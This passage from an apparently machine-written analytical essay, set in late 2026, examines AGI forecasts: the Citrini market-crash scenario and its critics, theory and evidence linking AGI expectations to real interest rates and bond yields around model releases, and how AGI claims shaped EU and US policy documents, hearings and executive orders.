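Citadel Securities, a trading firm that Ken Griffin also founded, responded within days with a report by Frank Flight. Among other objections, Flight noted that job advertisements for software engineers had risen by 11% in a year and that surveys showed stable daily use of generative AI at work. These figures contradicted the essay's account of early 2026, but they could not refute its scenario for 2028, and AI has become much more capable since then.

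Flight also argued that AI's ability to improve itself would not make companies adopt it faster and faster, because new technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Replacing office workers would take far more computing power than was in use. If companies all tried it at once, computing would become more expensive, and they would stop wherever it cost more than a person. This is a real brake on the spiral, which the essay said had none. The faster the price of computing falls, though, the weaker this brake would be.

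He also argued that higher productivity lowers prices and raises real incomes, so someone will spend the gains, and that the scenario requires wages to collapse and the owners of capital to spend nothing. The last condition is too strict, because total spending can fall even if owners spend much of what they gain. Suppose a company replaces $100 of wages, of which its workers spent $90, with $20 of AI and keeps $80 as profit. If the AI supplier spends its whole $20, the company's owners must spend or invest $70 of their $80, or 87.5%, to keep total spending the same. If they spend or invest only half, total spending falls from $90 to $60, though governments and central banks could make up the difference.

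Lichtenberg also supports Citrini with a historical argument. In Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, output per person grew while wages stagnated, which the economist Robert Allen named the "Engels' pause". Allen thinks a similar pause began in Britain and the United States in the early 1970s. If so, workers could go without a share of AI's benefits for decades, even if no crash follows. Flight instead cited John Maynard Keynes, who predicted in 1930 that rising productivity would lead to a 15-hour working week. People chose to buy more things instead of working less. That shows how demand can grow, but Keynes was not describing machines that could also do the jobs this demand creates.

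Linas thought the scenario's weak point was its speed. He calculated that the economy would have to change 10 to 12 times as fast as in any historical precedent, while every force that might slow the crisis failed at once.

The economist Paul Krugman focused more on the reaction. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, he compared the essay to Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which presented a Martian invasion as live news and, according to Krugman, sent thousands of Americans fleeing from their homes. Both works were labeled as fiction but borrowed a trusted format. Welles used the news bulletin, and the essay used the investment memo. The press coverage may be another similarity, though perhaps not one Krugman intended. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argued in 2013 that newspapers had greatly exaggerated the 1938 panic.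 In 2026, the claim that a work of fiction had crashed the market also made a good story for journalists, but the tariffs and COBOL announcement on the same day complicated it.

Citrini had already defended the essay in its preface, which says it was intended only to model a possibility few people had explored and was not "AI doomer fan-fiction". Askwho Casts AI, which made an audio version, notes that the ending returns readers to February 2026, when they still have time to prepare. The preface and ending answer the charge that Citrini claimed to know the future, but not Flight's objection that the spiral would slow down by itself.

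### What to buy and what to fear

Aschenbrenner told investors what to buy and Citrini warned them of a crisis, but both assume that AI will soon do most office work. Aschenbrenner's fund had bet against software companies such as Salesforce and Intuit, and defaults in that industry help to start Citrini's crisis. Aschenbrenner's November letter goes further than Citrini did, predicting that 80% of the companies in the S&P 500 will lose most of their value. They disagree mainly about who receives the money. Aschenbrenner expects AI companies and their suppliers to earn enough to reward their shareholders, while in Citrini's scenario the loss of wages drags the financial system down too.

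The two essays also spread differently. "Situational Awareness" gained authority over two years, first from Aschenbrenner's time at OpenAI and his famous backers, then from his returns. The Citrini essay reached millions in a weekend, more like the epidemics in Shiller's model, and news of falling shares gave people another reason to read it. Neither essay had to pass review in a bank's research department, where a supervisor might have asked Aschenbrenner for a probability or Citrini for evidence that spending would collapse.

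Aschenbrenner had more to lose than Citrini. He believed his forecast enough to risk almost all his wealth on it through the fund, although a sincere forecaster can still borrow too much. Citrini had called its story a scenario, so it will not have made a failed prediction if June 2028 arrives without a crisis.

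## Whether market prices reflect a belief that AGI is near

Aschenbrenner bet on AGI mostly by buying shares. But if investors in general expect AGI soon, the clearest sign may be in government bonds, because AGI would change how much people want to save.

### Why AGI should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expect transformative AI to bring either abundance or extinction should save less and borrow more. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and those who expect to be dead by then have no reason to. Borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract the remaining savings, so either expectation should raise the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting expected inflation.

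A standard formula in economics gives the size of the effect:

r = ρ + δ + θg

- r is the real interest rate per year.
- ρ is impatience, the extra return people want for waiting a year even if nothing else changes.
- δ is the yearly risk of death, which here means the death of everyone at once.
- θ measures how fast extra income loses its value as people get richer. If θ is 1, doubling people's spending halves the value to them of one more dollar.
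- g is the yearly growth of spending per person.

Chow and colleagues include the risk of death in ρ, but separating it makes the two effects of AI easier to see. The formula comes from comparing a dollar spent today with a dollar lent for a year. The loan returns 1 + r dollars. If θ is 1, growth reduces the value of each of those dollars to 1/(1 + g), and impatience reduces it again by 1/(1 + ρ). The chance that anyone is alive to spend them is 1 − δ. The lender breaks even when

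(1 + r)(1 − δ) / ((1 + ρ)(1 + g)) = 1

For small numbers, this is almost the same as r = ρ + δ + g. Chow and colleagues use 1% for ρ and 1 for θ, which gives these rates:

| Yearly growth | Real rate with no extinction risk | Real rate with a 1% yearly extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 4% |
| 10% | 11% | 12% |
| 30% | 31% | 32% |

The 30% row is their benchmark for transformative AI. The results depend heavily on θ. If θ is 2 instead of 1, growth of 10% implies a real rate of 21%.

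The rates in the table also apply only if investors are certain about future growth. Suppose they instead see a 20% chance of a decade of 10% growth and an 80% chance of a decade of 2% growth. The ten-year rate is then about 4.2%, only 1.2 points above the rate for ordinary growth. A bond's payout is worth more to investors if growth is slow, because they will be poorer, so the slow-growth case affects the rate more than its probability alone would suggest. Even with equal odds, the rate would be only about 6.2%.

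Very short timelines would still raise real interest rates substantially. In the January 2023 essay that preceded their paper, Chow and colleagues calculated that a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027 would add 13 percentage points to 30-year real rates, while a 20% chance by 2043 would add 1.1. Actual rates were far too low for the first forecast, so they concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the shortest timelines.

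Past data support the link between growth and interest rates, but only over a narrow range. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates have tended to come before faster growth. But the US data begin in 1999, so by 2022 they covered only two full, non-overlapping decades. Real rates in the data never rose above 5%, so applying the formula to 10% growth relies on theory.

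### Bond yields in late 2026

The US Treasury sells bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so their yields directly measure real interest rates. The ten-year yield was 2.95% in early December 2026 (Lange 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). That is almost exactly the formula's rate for 2% growth with no risk of extinction, and eight percentage points below its rate for 10% growth. Halperin told Roytburg that when Sam Altman and Dario Amodei talk about growth of 5%, 10% or more, they are describing a world with real rates near 10%.

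This is evidence against a belief in explosive growth, but not necessarily against a belief in AGI. An investor could agree with Greg Brockman that AGI has arrived and still accept 2.95% if they expect regulation, construction and slow-moving companies to keep growth near 2%.

The close match with the formula is also partly luck. At the end of 2022 the ten-year real yield was 1.6%, but Chow and colleagues' model predicted 2.8% even without transformative AI. If the model's rates are usually about a point too high, the rise since 2022, about 1.35 points, may be more informative than the level. If AI caused all of that rise, investors would see a little over a 20% chance of a decade of 10% growth.

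AI probably did not cause all of the three-to-four-point rise in real yields since 2021. Much of the rise came in 2022, and Chow and colleagues attributed that part to high inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tried to isolate the lasting part by estimating the natural rate, the short-term real rate that would remain once temporary disturbances had passed. The natural rate rose by only about one point, mostly between 2021 and 2023, and ChatGPT did not appear until the end of 2022. The rest of the rise in yields therefore came largely from temporary causes, such as the Federal Reserve's fight against inflation, and from the extra return investors want for holding long bonds.

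They then added up the changes in the natural rate during the three days around each important news event between 2020 and September 2025. News about government budgets accounted for about 20% of the rise. AI releases and Federal Reserve meetings accounted for none of it, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the remainder a puzzle.

Yields rose again in 2026. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the increase between late February and September was in real rates. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) linked the rise to bond sales by both governments and AI companies. Five large technology companies sold about $160 billion of dollar bonds in the first three quarters to help pay for data centres. *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that real yields rose 3.1 basis points (0.031 percentage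 points) more on days when these companies announced new bonds than on other days. The study covered 14 announcements since 2023, so if every one of those rises had lasted, they would add up to about 0.43 percentage points.

The economist Robin Brooks thinks public debt affects long-term yields more than borrowing for data centres does. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) points out that yields hardly moved when AI shares fell sharply in the first week of November. If borrowing for data centres had been pushing yields up, worries about data centres should have brought them down. One week is a short test, however, because companies still have to pay for chips they have already ordered.

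Data-centre borrowing can raise yields even if no bond investor believes in AGI, but it may show what the borrowers believe. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, argue that the five largest technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow as fast as their spending, which was $380 billion in 2025 and on course to double in 2026. They infer that the firms expect a productivity boom. Total private investment, however, has stayed roughly flat as a share of the US economy since 2018, according to Horwich (2026) in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, because falling investment in housing has offset the spending on data centres.

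Central bankers disagree about whether AI will push interest rates up or down. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, modestly raised his estimate of the natural rate of interest because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, expects AI to hold down inflation, which could allow lower rates.

The ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% on November 6, 2026, to 2.92% on November 16, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). The rise came just after METR published its assessment of Anthropic and could be cited as evidence that bond investors expect AGI, but, as with Nvidia's shares, a single move is not enough to establish its cause.

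### What happens to yields when a new model comes out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tries to separate the effect of AI from everything else that moves bonds by looking at yields around the release of new models. The formula implies that yields should rise if investors learn from a release that AI is progressing quickly, but yields fell.

The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Andrews and Farboodi followed yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after. Because many of these periods overlapped, they used a regression that allows several releases to affect yields on the same day. They repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years to see how often chance would produce such large changes.

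On average, yields fell by more than ten basis points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began 10 to 15 days before a release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models. When the test covered 15 days on each side of a release, such a large fall in ten-year yields rarely occurred by chance. With the full 30 days on each side, the result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing many kinds of bond.

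Andrews and Farboodi also used the median forecast date for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus to check whether each release was good or bad news about the pace of AI. The date moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases where it moved earlier. Investors therefore seem to have reacted to news about AI progress, but in the opposite direction to what Chow and colleagues predicted.

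MIT Sloan, the business school of Andrews's university, misreported the result in a summary, which said that bond prices fell. Bond prices move in the opposite direction to yields, which had fallen, so prices had risen. A reader of the summary could have concluded that investors were selling bonds, as people who expected AGI should.

Taken literally, the formula allows two explanations for lower yields: investors expected less growth, or they saw less chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance. Andrews and Farboodi calculated that each release would have to lower expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the reductions in expected growth would total 1.47 points, almost three-quarters of ordinary 2% growth. The reductions in the chance of an extreme outcome would total 2.93 points,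 which would require investors to have started with a chance of nearly 3% a year, or about one in four over a decade. Andrews and Farboodi find both results surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

The effect of AGI expectations on interest rates may depend on who receives the gains. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) gave a further reason for rates to rise, because people would compete for the wealth that buys control of AI labour. Maresca's 2026 model has the opposite result. If AI enriches shareholders and threatens wages, people who rely on their wages may save more and buy safe bonds, so yields fall even though the economy is expected to grow faster. Yields could also fall because shareholders buy the bonds, since rich people save a larger share of what they gain.

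In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron suggest instead that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this, as the price of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern around the releases.

Later studies have mostly found effects in the same direction but of a different size. Christensen and Rudebusch found that the natural rate fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points around 26 release dates, or about one basis point per release. Their three-day periods would have missed any fall a week earlier, and they measured the natural rate instead of yields, but the gap between their estimate and the earlier one is still large. The bond investor PIMCO also found, in *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates?*, that expected future rates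 had fallen around major releases since 2023. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download.

These studies examine many of the same releases in the same bond market, so they do not independently confirm one another. A better test would use new releases. Andrews and Farboodi's list ends nine months before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

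### Why share prices are a weaker test

Share prices attract more attention than bond yields, but they are harder to interpret. Until Anthropic listed in November 2026, both it and OpenAI were private, so most investors could buy shares only in their suppliers, partners and competitors. Competition could also erode profits, as Halperin warned.

Even with secure profits, faster growth can make shares less valuable. Suppose a company's dividends grow as fast as the economy forever. Its shares are then worth its next yearly dividend divided by r − g, the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate. With ρ at 1% and no risk of extinction, the formula gives these values:

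| Value of θ | Share value at 2% growth | Share value at 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times the dividend | 100 times the dividend |
| 2 | 33 times the dividend | 9 times the dividend |

In the first row, higher interest rates exactly cancel the benefit of higher dividends. In the second row, they outweigh it, and shares lose almost three-quarters of their value relative to the dividend. An investor who was sure that AGI would bring rapid growth could therefore have good reason to sell shares.

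In *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to their 2023 essay, Chow and colleagues argue for using real interest rates instead, because these rates affect the price of every asset. They also argue that share prices are hard to interpret because extinction risk lowers them, while rapid growth may raise them. A flat share price could therefore mean either that investors expect nothing unusual or that the two effects cancel out. Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting change in either the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares around model releases.

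### Whether believers would move the bond market

Bond yields reflect what investors believe only if investors act on their beliefs. Chow and colleagues accept that markets could be wrong, but reply that anyone who noticed the mistake could make an enormous profit. When rates rise by one point, US government bonds lose about 4% of their value on average. In 2023 private investors held about $17 trillion of these bonds, so a rise of three points would have cost them about $2 trillion. Roughly half of that loss would have come from bonds with more than ten years to run. Someone who expected the rise could have bet against the bonds and gained part of what their holders lost. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote publicly that he had made such a bet.

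*No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* objects that bettors whose money is tied up until AGI arrives will by then be either dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. (EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what is publicly known.) Someone who expects AGI soon would do better to spend more now, but no one person can spend enough to move interest rates.

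Chow and colleagues reply that the bettor does not have to wait for AGI, because yields would rise as soon as other investors changed their minds. The bet works if there are several years of clear warning before AGI, but not if AGI arrives almost overnight. The bettor also has to survive any losses in the meantime, and the collapse of Aschenbrenner's fund showed how hard that can be with borrowed money. Real yields have risen since 2023, so someone who made the bet then may have profited without being right about AGI.

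Another objection, from a reader of the appendix on share prices, is that banks and funds pay analysts to find underpriced shares, but nobody pays them to estimate whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% so that a client can decide how much to spend. If so, bond yields may reflect careful research on inflation and government debt but very little on AGI.

Ordinary households may not act on the belief either. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, told Horwich that he doubted many people connected a richer economy with becoming richer themselves. The US saving rate is close to a historic low, as the theory predicts for people who expect to be rich, but McKay's simpler explanation is that shareholders are spending some of their gains. Share prices have risen 80% since ChatGPT's release, and he estimates that shareholders spend about three cents of each extra dollar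 of wealth.

The formula also assumes that extra money becomes less useful as people get richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can bring new goods as well as more of the same ones. If AGI led to a treatment that added 50 healthy years to a person's life, someone who expected it might save hard to afford it. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could keep rates from rising in this way, although a risk of extinction would still push them up.

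Chow and colleagues are less worried about inequality. If only a few people in Silicon Valley became rich, everyone else would still want to save. But Chow and colleagues argue that wealthy investors have more influence on asset prices, so their wish to spend sooner would dominate. They also doubt that the economy could grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting. Maresca's later model casts doubt on the first argument, because the people who gain most from AI may hold shares while more worried savers set the price of bonds. If governments taxed AI profits and shared out the money, those savers could expect to be richer too, and would have less reason to accept a low return on bonds.

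## How AGI enters policy documents

Governments also plan around forecasts of AGI but rarely disclose where the forecasts came from. In 2025, the president of the European Commission said that AI would approach human reasoning within a year. Campaigners asked for the evidence, and the Commission had to disclose its sources.

### A sentence in a budget speech

On May 20, 2025, Ursula von der Leyen used a prediction about AI to argue for a more flexible EU budget. In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), she complained that the current long-term budget had committed 90% of its money from the start and left less than 4% flexible. AI was one of her examples of how quickly such plans go out of date. When officials negotiated that budget, she said, they had expected AI to "approach human reasoning" only in about 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already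 next year," she continued, before turning to storms, floods and heatwaves.

Von der Leyen didn't say who had made either forecast. The older one resembles the results of AI Impacts' surveys, in which researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by about 2061 in the first survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. The newer one resembles Dario Amodei's remark that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026". If those were her sources, she was comparing researchers' 50% date with an executive's earliest date, and much of the 24-year change came from switching forecasters. The researchers' own date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, which would have been enough to support her point.

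Her argument barely depended on the year. The next budget was due to run from 2028 to 2034, so AI that approached human reasoning in 2031 would disrupt it at least as much as AI that did so in 2026.

### What the Commission disclosed

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, requested the documents behind the sentence. L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* reports that the Commission took about three months to answer. The Commission said it had drawn on professional knowledge and scientific literature, and it named four experts: Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei, Jensen Huang and Sam Altman. Amodei, Huang and Altman ran companies that gain when people expect a lot from AI. The exception was Bengio, a professor in Montreal and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

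One link in the answer carried a tag that pointed to ChatGPT. Websites use such tags to see where their visitors come from, so a member of staff had probably found that page through the chatbot. This raises the possibility that officials looked for sources only after the ICCL asked for them. The tag doesn't show whether ChatGPT wrote the answer or who wrote the speech months earlier.

On November 10 the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract the statement. Seventy-three scientists signed on the first day, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), and more than 200 had signed within a week. The scientists dismissed the executives' forecasts as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" in the letter's opening paragraphs, which the blogger peberanek (2025) reprinted in *AI a velká očekávání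 (4)*. They argued that by repeating the forecasts without independent checks, the Commission was damaging its credibility and feeding a financial bubble. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* reports a stronger claim from the letter, that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning.

RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* quotes a Commission spokesperson, who replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year, only observing that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. "Responsible planning is not guessing the future, it's preparing for different scenarios," the spokesperson said. Von der Leyen's statement that "we expect this to happen already next year" doesn't follow that principle, because it describes only one scenario and gives it a date.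 The principle is sensible, though, and it fits the rest of her speech, in which she said that nobody could know where innovation would lead.

### How both sides changed the claim

In her May speech, von der Leyen spoke of AI approaching human reasoning, but many reports changed this to reaching it. MLex's summary had her claiming that AI would "reach human-level reasoning by next year", and L'Indipendente translated her verb into Italian as "reached". In a column for TechCentral.ie, *Politicians like experts, AI has visionaries, and that's a problem*, Walsh (2025) wrote that AI "will reach human-levels of reasoning in 2026", according to von der Leyen. Walsh also placed the speech in the previous week and asked, "Superintelligent AI? Really?"

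Von der Leyen had not mentioned superintelligence or AGI. The scientists had used both terms in their letter, but to describe the executives' claims. Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, applied the word "superintelligence" to her comments in the headline and second paragraph, then quoted her accurately further down. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), who had both signed the letter, also blurred the distinction in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, writing that she had "echoed the claims and speculation of tech CEOs" about AGI and superintelligence. Within six months, people objecting to exaggeration had done the most to turn a vague remark about reasoning into a prediction of machines that far exceed the best human minds.

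The scientists also left out Bengio when they told von der Leyen that she had relied on Amodei, Huang and Altman, and CADE, Combs and Walsh all repeated the list of three. L'Indipendente gave all four names and still found it significant that three were executives, a complaint that is accurate and damaging enough. The shorter list makes it look as if the Commission had consulted only people with something to sell, when it had also named one of the most cited scientists in the field. Kevin Roose had also cited Bengio as a voice from outside the companies, two months before the speech. But Bengio's presence on the Commission's list doesn't mean that he expected human-level reasoning in 2026, and the Commission may have named him to support a much looser claim about the direction of progress.

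The dispute then moved to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions but cannot overrule them or decide whether a machine reasons like a person. In November the ICCL complained about the ChatGPT link, arguing that public bodies should disclose any use of such tools. The Commission replied that its staff used AI daily and that "there is always human oversight", according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. The European Ombudsman's *What's new* (2026) lists a second case on March 26, about the Commission's failure to reply to correspondence regarding the speech. Neither case had led to a widely reported ruling by December 2026.

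### What happened in 2026

Von der Leyen's "next year" is almost over, and her prediction has held up better than the letter. The Navier–Stokes proof came in September, and GPT-6 Astra solved unfamiliar puzzles more efficiently than the median person. If "approach human reasoning" means solving hard problems as well as capable people do, AI has at least reached it. The prediction looks weaker if reasoning includes staying reliable through a long task, which was still Astra's weak point. Reporters attributed a stronger claim to her, that AI would reach the human level in general, and people still disagree about whether it has.

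The scientists were right that three of the Commission's sources had a financial interest, and that is a poor way to choose sources even if the forecast is correct. Their claim that no data supported the forecast was weaker. Two months before the speech, METR had published measurements of AI's time horizons that showed rapid, steady growth, though predicting a date for human-level reasoning from them required further argument. The Commission could have cited that work and the objections to it, along with the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which Bengio chaired and the EU supported. In that report, experts disagreed openly about whether progress would be slow or extremely fast. By November the Commission was distancing itself from the prediction, which turned out to be more accurate than its critics' view.

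### From a speech to a plan

The Commission had already mentioned AGI in a plan that involved spending, the AI Continent Action Plan, which it adopted in April 2025, a month before the budget conference. Shrishak and Birhane quote the Commission's expectation that the next generation of leading models would bring "a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". The plan's most expensive proposal was to build up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, for which the Commission hoped to raise €20 billion. The Commission also wanted to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

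Shrishak and Birhane treat the line about AGI as evidence that speculation had become policy. One test of this is how much of the plan depends on the line. Without it, the gigafactories would lose some of their justification, because a country needs that many chips in one place mainly to train the largest models. Most of the rest of the plan would not have to change. Hospitals and factories already wanted more computing power than Europe had, and officials worried about depending on American suppliers whether or not AGI was coming. "Towards" is also as vague here as "approach" was in the speech, since any improvement at all is a step towards AGI.

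Only some of the spending and environmental harm that Shrishak and Birhane list has much to do with AGI. They mention about €7 million over three years for GPT@EC, the Commission's in-house chatbot, and nearly €200 million for cloud contracts with Amazon and Microsoft between 2020 and 2024. Much of the cloud spending came before ChatGPT existed, and whether an office chatbot is worth having doesn't depend on what AI can do in 2030. Their strongest example is electricity. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's supply in 2024, and the country's environmental agency had warned that it was likely to miss its 2030 emissions targets. Expectations of AGI would add to emissions if they led governments to approve more data centres than ordinary demand justifies.

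Bieker and Nolan (2026), in *European AI FOMO*, argue that fear of missing out on AI was one of the main reasons the European Commission retreated from strict digital rules, alongside worries about security and competitiveness. An amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Fear of missing out doesn't require a belief in AGI, though. A government could weaken its rules because it expects AI to make accountants a little faster, and postponing them until 2027 would be an odd response if it expected AGI by then.

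### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, put AGI first in its annual list of recommendations. It urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second part of that definition comes close to superintelligence, so the commission was proposing a much harder goal than what most people mean by AGI.

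The original Manhattan Project built secret government laboratories to make the atomic bomb, whereas the commission's version would have relied on private companies. The commission wanted long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre firms, and the Defense Department's highest priority rating for the supplies they needed. Much of the money would therefore have gone to the companies whose forecasts had helped to make AGI seem urgent.

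Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. But most of the evidence in the commission's report concerned China's ambitions in AI generally, including investment and military uses. In *China Hawks Are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had not shown that China's government was trying to build AGI. Some Chinese companies plainly were trying to build it, including DeepSeek, whose founder had named AGI as the company's aim. The government's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 put more weight on getting existing AI into industry and public services, with a target of 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027.

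Chinese policy documents are harder to interpret in translation because the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", a much more modest category that includes today's chatbots. When the Communist Party's leadership called for developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* in April 2023, an English-speaking analyst could conclude either that China wanted better chatbots or that it had entered a race for AGI.

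An official report's claim about a rival country can matter more than any date it forecasts for AGI. Suppose a government values the outcome at 10 if both countries hold back, at 0 if it holds back while its rival races, and at 6 if it races itself, whatever the rival does. If the probability that the rival is racing is q, the expected value of holding back is 10(1 − q), which exceeds 6 only when q is below 40%. A report that raises the government's estimate of q from 30% to 50% is therefore enough to start a race. The rival then sees the crash programme and raises its own estimate, so the report can become true even if it was wrong when it was written. Van Lente described how promises turn into requirements for the people who make them, and a claim about a rival can similarly turn into a requirement for both governments to race.

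Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a related objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). All three took the prospect of superintelligence seriously, and Wang ran a company that supplied data to AI developers. They argued that a Manhattan Project for AI would be too large to hide, and that China would not wait for it to succeed. China might steal the models, or sabotage or attack the data centres. People who agree that AGI is near can therefore disagree about whether to race for it.

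Congress did not take up the programme in the following year. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that again made the comparison, likening the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The goal was now to speed up scientific research using AI and government data. Helberg had by then joined the State Department as an under secretary.

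### The hearing of June 2025

On June 25, 2025, seven months after the commission's report, the US House committee on competition with China held a hearing on why American AI had to lead. The witnesses were Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group; and Thomas Mahnken, who headed a think tank on defence strategy.

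Clark told the members that Anthropic expected extremely powerful systems within about 18 months and truly transformative technology around the end of 2026. Unlike von der Leyen's audience, they knew whose forecast it was and who paid the forecaster. That date has arrived, and whether the forecast was right depends on what Clark meant by "transformative". AI has transformed research mathematics and software writing, but the wider economy has changed far less than it did in the industrial revolution.

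The members' questions went beyond the hearing's theme of beating China. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of an AI that would then act independently and threaten everyone. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to follow human values and the laws that apply to people. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, asked about AI that does AI research.

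Some of these questions repeated arguments that AI safety researchers had been making for years, so the hearing is good evidence that the ideas had reached Congress, but not that Congress had examined them. None of the three witnesses doubted that very powerful AI was coming soon. Many researchers gave later dates, but the committee had invited no academic AI researcher who held that view.

A bill about AGI has to define the term. If the law applied only to AI that matches people in everything, a company could stay outside it by pointing to one ability its model lacked, such as lasting memory. If it applied to anything "general", it would cover chatbots from 2023. Legislators have mostly avoided this problem by using measurable quantities instead. California's law on frontier AI, for example, applies to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

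### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

The US government adopted the word "superintelligence" deliberately, whereas European journalists had turned von der Leyen's remark into a claim about superintelligence by accident. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, and President Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they meant AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order didn't change the legal definition. Agencies' duties stayed the same, but the same term now covered both a program that sorts invoices and a machine more intelligent than any living scientist.

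This makes official documents harder to interpret. Before the order, an agency that wrote about superintelligence was probably discussing a possible future technology, but now it may mean ordinary software such as a spelling checker. A researcher who counts the word in federal documents to see whether officials expect superintelligence will find a sudden jump in autumn 2026 that reflects no change in anyone's beliefs. Officials who want to warn about AI that far exceeds human ability have also lost the obvious term for it.

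The accord has little to do with the grand name. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. An auditor can do this work without knowing what AGI is or when it will come. The public can check in January whether each company has hired one.

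Trump's remarks on AI changed direction several times that autumn. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. The accord followed on September 29, and on October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Early in November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

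Someone could quote any of these remarks as the American position. Together, they fit a president who had come to accept some oversight but still cared most about staying ahead of China. They are very little evidence of when he expected AGI. The accord and the task force are better guides to policy because they assigned named people work with a deadline.

Scepticism about AGI has also reached the White House. In August 2025, after GPT-5 had disappointed many enthusiasts, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He reasoned that the leading models performed similarly and that none had pulled ahead by improving itself. This was a fair description of that summer. Fifteen months later, METR found that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, so the process Sacks had dismissed was probably under way. A single product launch is too little evidence for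 an official to declare either that the danger is over or that AGI is imminent.

### How officials hear about AGI

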